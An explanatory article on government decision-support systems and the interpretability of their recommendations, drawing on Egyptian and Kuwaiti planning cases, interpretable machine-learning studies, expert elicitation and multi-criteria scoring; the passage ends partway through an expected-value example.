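# Decision-support systems for national policy and the interpretability of their recommendations

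## What a policy decision-support system is, and what it means to inspect its advice

A decision-support system is a computer system that helps people compare options and leaves the choice to them. Governments have used such systems since at least the 1980s to test customs tariffs, exchange-rate policies and five-year plans, and more recently to read evidence and draft advice. A system's recommendation is the option, or ranking of options, that it puts forward. The decision-maker is the minister, cabinet or senior official who makes the choice and is accountable for it.

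Decision-makers have to defend their choices, so they need to know what a recommendation is based on and what would change it. A system's interpretability is the degree to which a person can find this out.

### The parts of a system, and one question followed through them

*Model-Centered Government Decision Support Systems for Socioeconomic Development in the Arab World* (Khorshid, 2004) divides a system into a database, a set of models, a user interface and the decision-maker's own insights. More generally, a system has a knowledge base (the stored facts, rules, causal links and expert judgements), a reasoning method that derives a result from it, and an interface through which people ask questions and read answers. The decision-maker's insights count as a component because the computer can only work on the part of a problem that somebody has formalised, and a person has to handle the rest.

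In one of Khorshid's cases, Egypt's Minister of Planning asked in September 2001 for a tool to help write and test the national plan for 2002–2007. The country had slow growth, too little foreign currency, high unemployment and a growing government deficit. A computer cannot directly answer "What should the plan be?", so the planners narrowed the question to three scenarios. One continued the policies of the 1990s, one sought the highest growth, and one aimed to remove the current deficit in the balance of payments.

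The knowledge base was mainly a social accounting matrix, a square table that gives each part of the economy a row for its income and a column for its spending, with totals that have to match. The builders added figures on labour and public funds. The reasoning method was a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for how producers, households, government and foreign trade respond to one another. The computer solves them for prices and quantities that are consistent across the whole economy. Builders of such models must also choose a "closure", which determines which quantities adjust so that the equations balance (whether investment follows savings, for instance, or the other way round). This choice can change the results, though a minister is unlikely to think to ask about it. The Egyptian team's closure combined elements from two schools of economics. The interface produced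 indicators and reports on request so that planners could compare the scenarios.

Ranking the scenarios requires a judgment about how to trade one goal against another. Suppose the growth scenario brings more jobs and a larger external deficit than the external-balance scenario. Someone has to decide how much deficit a job is worth, whether by explicit weights, a minimum standard for each goal or argument, because the accounts and equations can't determine it. Once someone has fixed the weights, the computer can rank the scenarios, for example with external balance first, growth second and the old policies third. This ranking depends on the data, the equations, the closure, the weights and the decision to consider only these three scenarios, but the list itself shows none of them.

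Khorshid reports that the minister and his experts became more confident in the plan's projections and also wanted to use the tool for follow-up work. But Khorshid wrote the technical report on these scenarios, so he is judging his own work. The minister's greater confidence also doesn't mean the projections were any better.

### Why accuracy is hard to prove

National policy provides much less evidence for checking decisions than lending or benefits administration does. A bank that scores loan applications sees thousands of similar cases and learns within a few years which borrowers repaid, although it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A benefits office can audit a sample of its awards against the rules.

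Management research has long studied this difference. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between structured decisions, which recur and have a definite procedure, and unstructured ones, which are new, important and have no agreed method. Reordering stock is structured because a formula gives the quantity to buy when supplies fall below a threshold. Strategic planning is mostly unstructured. A few senior people do it, rarely the same way twice, and Gorry and Morton concluded that its quality is hard to appraise. They were writing about companies, but the quality of a cabinet's planning is even harder to appraise.

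A 's track record is weak evidence of its accuracy when it covers only a few cases. If a loan model is right in 90% of 10,000 independent cases, sampling error leaves its true accuracy uncertain by less than one percentage point either way. A policy system that was right about all five decisions it advised on may still be unreliable, because a system that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty tries. This calculation assumes that somebody can tell afterwards whether the advice was right.

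Often nobody can check whether policy advice was right, because evaluating any policy requires a claim about what the rejected option would have done. In 1993, for example, Kuwait's government wanted an estimate of its losses from the 1990 Iraqi invasion to put before a United Nations compensation body. Khorshid describes how the project team modelled the economy up to 2000 with and without the invasion to work out the loss. No later statistics can correct the path without the invasion, because it never happened. The planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, made this difficulty part of their definition of a "wicked" problem. Their ten characteristics, which *Wicked Problems* reproduces, include the lack of any immediate or ultimate test of a solution, and the fact that each attempt is a "one-shot operation" with no chance to learn by trial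 and error.

Rittel and Webber also argued that social policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, because a plural society has no objective definition of equity or the public good. That may be too strong, since a forecast inside a policy can certainly be false, but people do disagree about goals. Egypt's government initially agreed on three aims for its 1986 customs reform: a consistent tariff structure, more revenue and little harm to people on low incomes. The ministries then fought for months over the actual tariffs.

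Individual decisions can raise disputes of this kind too. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes how the French family allowance fund scored claimants for the risk of overpayment or fraud, and how civil society groups objected that the criteria discriminated against disabled people and single mothers. These groups were disputing the policy behind the scores. An auditor can still check whether the fund overpaid a particular claimant without settling that dispute.

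Another difficulty is that a national choice changes what the model describes. Approving one more mortgage barely affects the housing market, but a government that floats its currency changes what importers, exporters and holders of dollars do, and a model built on their earlier behaviour may no longer describe them. Egypt floated its currency in 2003 to close the gap between the bank price of the dollar and the black-market price. Planners then had to update the projections of the 2002–2007 plan, which had barely begun.

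In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Bigelow and Davis (2003) explain that validating a model means checking that it is fit for the decision it serves. This is fairly straightforward where the theory is settled and the data are reliable, but planners often have neither. Hodges, also at RAND, went further in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991). He judged that most of the central models in combat analysis could never be adequately validated, and argued that such models still have legitimate uses, provided people are clear about the logic of each use.

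A decision-maker who cannot rely on a track record has to judge the grounds of the advice, such as whether the trade figures are current, whether the assumed response of exports is plausible, and whether this government would accept the weights. Such inspection gives weaker assurance than a long record of success would, and a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong. But inspection catches the kinds of faults Khorshid found in systems built for a single problem, where the developer's own interests influenced the structure and important factors could be left out.

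### Publishing, understanding, explaining, contesting

People use the word "transparency" for several different things, and a government can provide one of them without the others.

In the Egyptian case, publishing the system's code would give outsiders the equations, but they would also need the accounting matrix and the scenario settings to reproduce a result, and some training in economics to understand it. Publication is still useful because specialists can check the code for errors. It helps less with neural networks, the layered statistical models behind today's AI systems. These are a standard example of a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot readily understand. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, attributes this difficulty to the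 networks' complexity, which publishing the code does not reduce.

Understanding how a system works means being able to outline how its results respond to its inputs. In an economic model, for example, a weaker currency makes imports more expensive, so buyers turn to domestic goods and the trade balance improves. An official can know this without having seen the model's code.

Explaining why one option came first in a particular run is a narrower task than understanding the model in general. Someone who knows the model well may still be unable to guess which of forty assumptions decided a close result.

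Being able to contest an output is a matter of power as much as knowledge. A person who disagrees needs some way to propose a different assumption, have the system run again and get a reply from somebody who can change the advice. Kuwait's planners did something like this when they took their medium-term plan to the Supreme Planning Council for endorsement, and used the system to test further measures that the council asked for. During the Egyptian customs reform, the team building the model kept returning to the six ministries that the tariffs affected most. Khorshid says that numbers gradually replaced abstract opinions and that the ministries reached agreement after a month. The ministries did not need to read the program for that. (Their agreement was no proof that the numbers were right, of course.)

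### Faithful explanation, over-reliance and automation bias

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, rather than a plausible reason added afterwards. For example, a tariff system might rank a flat rate first because it raises the most revenue, while the accompanying text says that the flat rate protects poor households. Even if the rate does protect them, that is not why it ranked first. An analyst can test the explanation by removing household incomes from the calculation. If the order doesn't change, the explanation was unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, because a minister who cares about poor households will believe that the ranking already takes them into account.

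Over-reliance means acting on a system's wrong advice despite being able to discover the error. Medaglia mentions an AI model that the European Parliament deployed to answer questions about its historical archives, which misidentified the first President of the European Commission. An official who copied the wrong name into a briefing when they could have checked it in a reference book would be over-relying on the model. Policy advice also contains subtler errors. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns in *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* that wrong answers from language models (AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents) often sound plausible and take knowledge of the field to detect. It adds that a machine-written first draft can favour some political principles over others without anyone having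 decided that it should.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. For example, an official who receives two cost estimates might check a colleague's line by line but file the one from the department's software without reading it. She has shown automation bias even if the software's estimate is right and no harm follows, and the result is over-reliance if the estimate is wrong. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. An official with twenty minutes before a cabinet meeting may over-rely on a system she does not trust because she has no time to check its advice.

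### A short history

Decision-support systems came from management research. Gorry and Morton, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that computers had spread quickly through companies between 1955 and 1970 but had hardly affected how managers made decisions. They thought the usual remedy of more and better data was mistaken, because most managers had enough information but lacked good methods for processing it. They proposed that analysts and managers work together to build systems for unstructured decisions, starting from the manager's own unspoken picture of the organisation. The expert systems of the 1980s instead stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Writing the rules took a great deal of labour, but such a system could list the rules it had applied, which made its advice comparatively easy to inspect.

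Egypt's cabinet founded its Information and Decision Support Center in 1985, the first centre of its kind in the Arab countries. *Managing Institutionalization of Strategic Decision Support for the Egyptian Cabinet* (El Sherif, 1990) describes 28 large projects in the cabinet's programme, on subjects such as debt, customs reform and energy pricing. Much of the work was routine data handling. On the customs team, 22 of the 32 people entered or validated data. The debt project spent 18 months bringing more than 5,000 foreign loans, worth around 45 billion dollars, into one system, which let negotiators quickly compare rescheduling terms in talks with 14 countries. *Transforming the Decision-Making Process in Egypt* (Kamel, 2009) describes a cabinet that was "data rich and information poor" and dealt mostly with long-running issues whose priority changed with politics. Kamel also reports that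 a 1981 decree had required information centres in every province, but that by 1987 they had made no significant difference, partly because offices treated information as their own property.

Kuwait's Ministry of Planning worked with the United Nations to build a more ambitious, general system with a store of economic models and an Arabic interface, which supplied the projections for the 1995–2000 plan. Khorshid found few others like it in the region. Such systems were expensive, specialists were scarce, and senior officials did not much understand or accept them. Maintenance was a problem even in the systems he considered successful. Most of the favourable evidence on these systems comes from people who helped to build them, so the accounts of what the systems contained are probably more reliable than the claims about their benefits.

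Language models are the newest type of policy decision-support system. In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*). British officials use a language-model tool called Redbox to summarise policy documents.

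A language model's knowledge and way of reasoning are stored in the same learned numbers, so an official cannot open a separate knowledge base and delete a wrong entry, as the Egyptian planners could with a cell in their accounting table. Redbox partly gets around this by letting users upload documents for the model to work from. Users can then check its summary against those documents, although the model may still mix in things it learned in training.

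## Choosing the kind of system and building its knowledge base

Early in 2003, after Egypt's government had decided to float the pound, the Minister of Planning asked a research group at Cairo University for a tool to estimate what the float would do to the economy. The estimates could not change that decision, but Khorshid reports that they helped the minister choose further measures to soften its effects. A team that had set out to determine whether Egypt should float the pound might well have built a different and less useful tool.

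### Framing the commission

A commission should start by establishing who will take the decision, by when, and which parts of it are still open. Kuwait's proposed fiscal reform was still open to change in February 1999, when the Minister of Planning asked Kuwait University to estimate how it would affect the economy up to 2005. Officials from the planning and finance ministries then went through the results to adjust the policies.

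A hypothetical finance ministry whose country is running out of foreign currency could keep the fixed exchange rate and license imports, devalue once by 20%, or float the currency. If the ministry overlooks a fourth option, such as borrowing abroad, the system's calculations will not add it. The ministry should therefore debate the list of options before anyone builds the system.

The ranking of options can depend on the time horizon. A devaluation raises import prices within weeks, while exporters may need a year or two to find new customers, so the same model could rank devaluation last at six months and first at three years. The ministry also has to decide early which groups' losses to measure separately. A model with one average household produces a single figure for the fall in living standards, even if families who buy imported medicine lose far more than farmers who sell abroad. Adding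 separate groups later may mean rebuilding the data.

The minister should also say beforehand what answer would change her choice. For example, would she still float the currency if food prices rose by 15%, or by 30%? If she names a figure, the builders know which quantity to estimate and how precisely. Her answer also gives a rough idea of what the tool is worth. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the result changes her choice, and such a change would save 50 million dollars on average, the tool is worth about 5 million dollars before its costs.

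A ministry shouldn't build a system if no result from it would change the decision. It also shouldn't build one to settle a dispute about goals, which no model can do. A decision due in ten days leaves no time to check a new model, and one economist with a spreadsheet can answer many of the questions that ministries turn into software projects. Khorshid thought that the low cost of tools built for a single problem made up for their lack of flexibility. A ministry that can't promise staff to maintain a general system should probably commission one of these tools instead.

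Even a tool that predicts reasonably well may not improve results. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, describes two Swiss trials of software that estimated jobseekers' prospects. A randomised trial in 21 employment offices found no statistically significant effect on whether people later had jobs, and caseworkers did not much accept the tool. Caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg also disliked the tool, and its forecasts were rather poor, yet people returned to work faster. These trials concern individual jobseekers, but they give reason to ask who will act differently once the system exists.

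### The main kinds of system

Suppliers and textbooks usually classify systems by what they store or process. VLOCA, a Flemish knowledge hub, for example, lists communication-, data-, document-, knowledge- and model-driven systems. A buyer is probably better off starting from the question the system must help answer.

| Kind | Question it suits | What it needs | What people can inspect | How it typically fails |
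|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base | Does this option or situation meet known conditions? | Specialists who can state the conditions and exceptions | Every rule, and the list of rules behind a result | It meets a situation that nobody wrote a rule for, or two rules conflict |
| Causal map or Bayesian network | What affects what, and how likely is an outcome? | Experts' causal links, and probabilities in the case of a network | Each link with its sign or probabilities | A link is missing, or the probabilities look more exact than the experts' knowledge |
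| Economic or system-dynamics simulation | How will an option work through the economy over time? | Consistent accounts or time series, equations, assumptions about behaviour | Data, equations and settings, though mostly by specialists | One buried assumption drives the result, or people change their behaviour after the policy |
| Model learned from data | Which of many similar cases will have a certain outcome? | Thousands of past cases with known outcomes | The whole formula if the model is readable; otherwise inputs, outputs and approximate explanations | Conditions change, or the model picks up accidents of the data |

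A Bayesian network adds probabilities to a causal map. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, and the computer uses these tables to update all the other probabilities when somebody enters a new fact. The tables grow quickly as causes are added. If capital flight depends on three causes, each of which can be low, medium or high, the experts have to supply 27 sets of probabilities, and with five causes they need 243. Experts can't judge that many combinations separately, so builders either simplify the network or fill most of the table by formula. If they use a formula, it is part of the knowledge base, and an inspector should see it.

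Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes a currency crisis hard to model. When reserves fall, people buy dollars, and that lowers reserves further. System-dynamics models are designed for such loops. They represent reserves as a stock, like water in a bath, add export earnings and subtract import payments each month, and let the new level affect the following month's dollar purchases.

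The finance ministry would probably want a simulation for the main comparison and perhaps a few rules to warn when reserves are dangerously low. It could hardly use a model learned from data to choose an exchange-rate policy, because a country may have had only three or four devaluations in its history. The ministry could use such a model for a part of the problem with many cases, such as predicting which importers will default.

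### Readable models and black-box models

A team that learns a model from data has to choose between one that people can read and a black-box model with explanations added afterwards. Rudin (2018) argues for the readable kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

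A program found these rules by minimising the sum of the model's error rate on past cases and a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the program solved the Florida case in under a minute.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

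Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes can't be fully faithful. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the cases, and users don't know which tenth. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's outputs may use different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, if a black box ranked provinces for investment by their roads, an explanation could wrongly attribute the ranking to poverty because the poorest provinces also had the worst roads.

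Rudin's point about outside knowledge seems especially relevant to cabinets. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A minister who has heard privately that a neighbouring country will close its border faces the same problem. Unless she can see whether the model already includes a closure, she may count it twice or not at all.

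Räz accepts what Rudin says about explanations but not her claim about accuracy. In his tests on Swiss records, with 160,000 to 180,000 jobseekers a year, interpretable models were slightly less accurate than black boxes at predicting who would draw benefits in each of the first 12 months of unemployment. He measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a person who stayed unemployed than to one who didn't. For jobseekers registered in 2018, the best black box, a sum of 500 decision trees, ordered 770 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per factor and some joint effects of two factors, ordered 761 correctly, and logistic regression, the traditional method, 744. For 2019, the year Räz had set aside for the final test, the scores were 762, 759 and 759 respectively.

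Size is the bigger problem. The full boosting machine had 57 curves and 30 joint effects, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Rudin herself cites the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once. Räz could drop a third of the factors with little loss of accuracy, but a version with only five main factors got just under 740 pairs right on the 2015 data, down from 768. The curves also had jagged spikes, for example in the effect of income, which a specialist in the field judged to be artefacts. Similar spikes could have gone unnoticed in a black box. Räz smoothed them with a modest loss of accuracy.

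An overall score can also hide the errors that matter most, so the commission has to specify which mistakes are worse. Allan (2019), in *Profiling of Registered Unemployed*, compared three methods on 256,703 spells of unemployment in Estonia. Logistic regression was about as accurate overall as two methods that combine many decision trees, but the tree methods correctly identified more of the people who became long-term unemployed. In the Swiss data, about a fifth of jobseekers became long-term unemployed, so a model that predicted this for nobody would be right about 80% of the time but would identify none of them.

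No interpretable method works best on every problem, so a ministry cannot simply specify one, and builders have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no predictions, the methods had no consistent ranking, and the best one could not be predicted from a dataset's characteristics. Methods that aim for very small models also took significantly longer to train.

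People may not find readable models easier to understand, either. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study in real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that readable models were not inherently easier to explain. This supports Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate, but weakens part of the reason for preferring them.

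Defenders of black boxes can also try to measure how good an explanation is. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn the explanation back into a predictor. They add up the effects it gives for each factor, without any further fitting, and check how closely the total matches the black box's output on new cases. Across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, the best explanation method depended on how strongly the factors were related to one another. Some widely used quality measures even gave better scores to a deliberately damaged explanation. Economic data are full of related factors, such as inflation, interest rates and the exchange rate, so a supplier's claim that its explanations are "faithful" means little without such a test. A good score shows that the explanation can reproduce the black box's outputs, but it doesn't quite prove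 that the black box worked that way.

Papadakis, Christou and colleagues (2024) developed software that learns readable rules from local-government data, which they describe in *Explainable and transparent artificial intelligence for public policymaking*. They claim that it loses hardly any performance, but they evaluated their own software, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to balance performance against explainability. *Data science as knowledge creation* describes a project at a Dutch inspectorate where complex models predicted better, but the project team sometimes preferred simple ones because inspectors and analysts could work on them together.

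For national choices, the case for readable models seems stronger than these results suggest. Räz needed well over 100,000 people a year to measure a gap of a few pairs in a thousand. A ministry with only four past devaluations to study could never show that a black box had such an advantage, so choosing one would mean giving up readability for an unproven gain. Where there are many cases, a sensible minimum is Rudin's proposal that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

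### Eliciting expert judgement

Much of the knowledge base for a national decision has to come from people, because there are too few records. Builders need answers from them that could later prove right or wrong, and a question like "What do you think about devaluation?" produces a general discussion instead.

In a structured interview, each expert gets the same questions in the same order. The finance ministry might ask, "If we devalue by 20%, by what percentage will the volume of non-oil exports have changed after two years?" The interviewer asks for a low and a high figure before the best estimate, since people who name a best estimate first tend to stay too close to it. He then asks for the expert's reasons and what would change her mind. Experts often can't state the rules they use, so it also helps to go through real cases. A central banker who says she watches reserves may recall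 that in the last crisis she reacted to queues outside exchange offices. The interviewer writes down the rule he thinks he has heard and reads it back to her.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, lets experts respond to each other without meeting. They answer separately, and a coordinator sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from setting the answer. But experts may also move towards the middle because it is comfortable, so the final round can overstate their agreement. Builders should therefore keep the first-round answers.

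Neither method shows which experts judge well. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the builders know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two ranges between her figures and 5% above her highest.

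Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least this far from those shares by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions. For Expert A, two true values fall below the lowest figure, eight and nine fall in the two middle ranges, and one falls above the highest, which gives a score of about 0.83. For Expert B, five true values fall in each of the four ranges. He is overconfident, because half of the true values lie outside a range that should have contained nine in ten, and his score is about 0.0001.

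Cooke multiplies this by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who answers "between zero and a billion" is well calibrated but uninformative. Even if B's information score is twice A's, his weight is still less than a thousandth of hers. Users of the method often also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

Good test questions are hard to write for policy. Builders can ask about export growth after devaluations in other countries, but an expert who remembers the figures isn't showing judgement, and one who answers well about Turkey may answer badly about the home country. Statisticians still disagree about how far good performance on test questions carries over to the real ones. The method also works only for quantities with a true value, so it can't weight people's views on which causes belong in the model or whose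 losses matter most.

### Writing the knowledge down

Builders can write a judgement as a rule: *if reserves cover less than three months of imports and the black-market dollar costs over 15% more than the official one, then warn that the fixed rate is at risk, unless a foreign loan is already agreed.* The exception after "unless" is often the most valuable part, and experts tend to mention it last. As a rule base grows, two rules may apply to the same situation and give opposite results, so someone has to decide which takes priority and record the decision.

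A signed causal link records only the direction of an effect. It is an arrow marked plus if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and minus if it moves in the opposite direction. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of the overall effect. For example, devaluation raises import prices (plus), higher prices reduce imports (minus), and imports worsen the trade balance (minus), so this path improves the balance. But devaluation also raises the price of imported cotton (plus), more expensive cotton reduces clothing exports (minus), and exports improve the balance (plus), so this path worsens it. The map doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show the ministry that it needs to know the size of both.

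Each entry also needs a record of where it came from, when, and who entered it, partly because people make copying errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the items on a 130-item form, more than half the forms will contain a mistake. A knowledge base of 130 entries has the same problem, and nobody can trace a wrong figure to its source if the source wasn't recorded.

A complete entry for the invented finance ministry could look like this:

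| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and statement | E-41: A devaluation raises the volume of non-oil exports |
| Form | Causal link, plus; most of the effect comes after 6 to 24 months |
| Size | For a 20% devaluation: 6% after two years (5% chance of less than 1%, 5% chance of more than 14%) |
| Conditions | Exporters can get credit and imported materials; excludes tourism |
| Source | Interviews with five trade economists, 14–18 September 2026, weighted by 20 test questions; customs records since the last devaluation |
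| Evidence against | Clothing exports did not rise after the last devaluation |
| Dissent | One of the five expects 0–2%, because most exporters set their prices in dollars; see E-41b |
| Entered and checked by | Trade desk, 2 October 2026; a second analyst compared it with the interview notes on 5 October |
| Expires | 30 September 2027, or at once if the exchange-rate system changes or banks stop lending to exporters |
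| Used in | Trade-balance equation; export forecast |

If a minister learns that the banks are about to stop lending, she can see from the conditions that the 6% no longer holds. The analysts can see from "Used in" which results to run again when the entry changes.

### Disagreement and expiry

When experts disagree, builders should first check that they all understood the question the same way. One economist may have meant the volume of exports and another their value in dollars. If a real difference remains, averaging the estimates can make things worse. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a devaluation sets off a bank run, because she thinks the banks hold few dollar debts, and another gives 90%, because he thinks they hold many. The average, 50%, matches neither expert's view of the banks. The ministry could ask the banks what they owe. If it can't find out, it should keep both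 views as separate entries, as in E-41b, and run the system with each. If the same option comes out on top in both runs, the dispute need not delay the decision.

Entries go out of date at different speeds. A figure for the area of farmland may stay accurate for a decade, while a judgement about public confidence in the currency may not last a month. Each entry therefore needs its own expiry date, an event that would make it invalid sooner, and a person responsible for renewing it. When an entry expires, the system should mark every result that uses it rather than quietly delete the entry, which would change the results without anyone knowing why.

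Models learned from data can also become less accurate over time. In the Swiss study, gradient boosting, another black-box method that combines decision trees, ordered 767 of 1,000 pairs correctly in 2018 and 750 in 2019. Logistic regression improved from 744 to 759 over the same period. Räz couldn't fully explain this. An agency that had chosen gradient boosting based on the 2018 results would have had the worse of the two models a year later.

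Upkeep is easy to neglect because nobody announces it. Even the tool for Egypt's 2002–2007 plan suffered from this, according to Khorshid.

### Adding expert knowledge to OTT in Estonia

OTT is a tool that the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund uses to predict which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. Although it concerns individuals rather than national strategy, it offers a rare test of what expert knowledge adds to a model learned from data. Before 2020, counsellors worked through roughly 45 indicators by hand, according to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026). *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) reports that the fund tried the tool in five offices during its development.

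In *Augmenting public sector data-driven decision support systems with expert knowledge*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Leets (2022) added knowledge from caseworkers and the project's data scientists to a data-driven decision-support model. Leets found "some evidence" that the combined model can predict better on new data and follow the rules of the field more closely. The closer fit to the rules is not very surprising, since the experts had supplied knowledge of that kind. The better prediction is more interesting, because adding people's opinions could easily have made it worse. Still, this is one thesis about one tool, and Leets's claim is cautious.

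Asking the staff had another benefit, since counsellors had little trust in tools developed without them, according to the OECD entry. The entry also says that newer staff used the first version of OTT more than experienced colleagues did. The fund interviewed counsellors from the start for the second version, which it began to pilot in April 2026. It retrains this version periodically, and the model doesn't change between retrainings. A buyer should notice that the entry's summary credits the new version with "above 98% forecast accuracy", while the text further down gives that figure only as an expectation that the pilot is testing.

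Leets suggests that the technique could help where past cases with known outcomes are scarce or conditions change often, as in much of national policy. But he could test it because he knew which of thousands of Estonian jobseekers had later found work. A finance ministry that adds its experts' views to a model of devaluation has no comparable set of cases to check them against.

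## Turning the knowledge base into a ranking of options

A finished knowledge base can hold good estimates of what each option would do and still leave open which option is best. Somebody has to combine the estimates into a ranking. Several established methods do this, and they can produce different rankings from the same estimates.

In a hypothetical example, the government of a country that imports most of its grain wants to protect the food supply. Option A is a state grain reserve, option B is a set of long-term import contracts, and option C is a subsidy for domestic farmers.

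### Weighted scoring

In weighted scoring, officials score each option on every criterion and give each criterion a weight. The total for an option is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. The government in the example uses scores from 0 to 100, which its experts supplied. A high cost score means that the option is cheap.

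| Option | Cost (weight 0.4) | Security (weight 0.4) | Speed (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grain reserve | 40 | 90 | 60 | 64 |
| B: import contracts | 80 | 45 | 90 | 68 |
| C: farm subsidies | 30 | 70 | 20 | 44 |

B wins, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 68.

Adding up the scores assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. B has half of A's security score but is cheaper and quicker. That trade-off may be unacceptable if a low security score means that bread runs out, and a government that thinks so should set a minimum security score. With a minimum of 50, B drops out and A wins. The formula also doesn't include probabilities, so the experts had to combine the chance of a foreign export ban and the damage it would do into a single security score.

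Weights are easy to get wrong because they only make sense together with the scales. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a guide for officials last updated in 2024, gives the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0. If the grain ministry rescales its scores this way but keeps its weights, B's lead over A shrinks from 4 points to about 0.6, although the options have not changed. To preserve the original comparison, the ministry would need weights of about 0.38 for cost, 0.35 for security and 0.27 for speed.

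The guide therefore recommends "swing weighting". Participants look at the difference between the best and worst option on each criterion and decide which of these swings matters most. The criterion with that swing gets 100 points, and one whose swing they think matters half as much gets 50. An analyst then converts the points into weights. In the guide's example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in their choice.

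The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its rules for appraising public spending, recommends against simple weighting and scoring. It accepts swing weighting, but only for shortlisting options. It also describes swing weighting as a way to weigh opinions objectively, which seems too generous. The technique corrects a mistake about scales, but people still have to say how much each swing matters to them.

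### Sensitivity analysis and switching values

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change an assumption and see whether the ranking changes. An assumption's switching value is the value at which the recommended option changes.

Suppose the grain ministry moves a weight d from cost to security. A scores 50 points higher on security than on cost, so its total rises by 50d, while B scores 35 points lower, so its total falls by 35d. B's 4-point lead disappears when 85d = 4, or when d is about 0.047. So B wins if security has a weight of 0.40 and loses if it has 0.45. Few ministers could say which of these weights is closer to their view, so the recommendation of B is fragile.

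Other disagreements don't change which option ranks first. If the ministry moves weight from cost to speed, B keeps its lead until cost has no weight at all, so an argument about those two criteria can wait. C can't win with any set of weights, because A scores higher on all three criteria, which analysts describe by saying that A "dominates" C.

Scores have switching values too. If B's security score were 35 instead of 45, A and B would tie, so it may be worth asking the experts how sure they are of the 45.

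The UK government's guide includes a table in which a small change of weights reverses the top two of four options. With the original weights, Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5. Adding 10 percentage points to the second criterion's weight and taking 5 each from the first and fourth puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the guide's earlier table and 80 in this one, with no explanation. With a score of 40, C would trail A under both sets of weights, at 68.5 and 75 points. If the discrepancy is a copying error, it affected the ranking more than the change of weights the table was meant to demonstrate.

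### Expected value

The next method deals with uncertainty openly. Analysts list the futures that might occur, estimate each option's net benefit in each future and multiply it by that future's probability. The expected value of an option is the sum:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first future and v₁ is the option's net benefit in it. The probabilities add up to 1.

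The grain example has two futures, one in which the world market works normally and one in which the main exporting countries ban exports. The net benefits below, in billions of dollars, are invented.

| Option | Normal market | Export ban |
|---|---|---|
| A: grain reserve | 2 | 9 |
| B: import contracts | 6 | 1 |
| C: farm subsidies | 1 | 7 |

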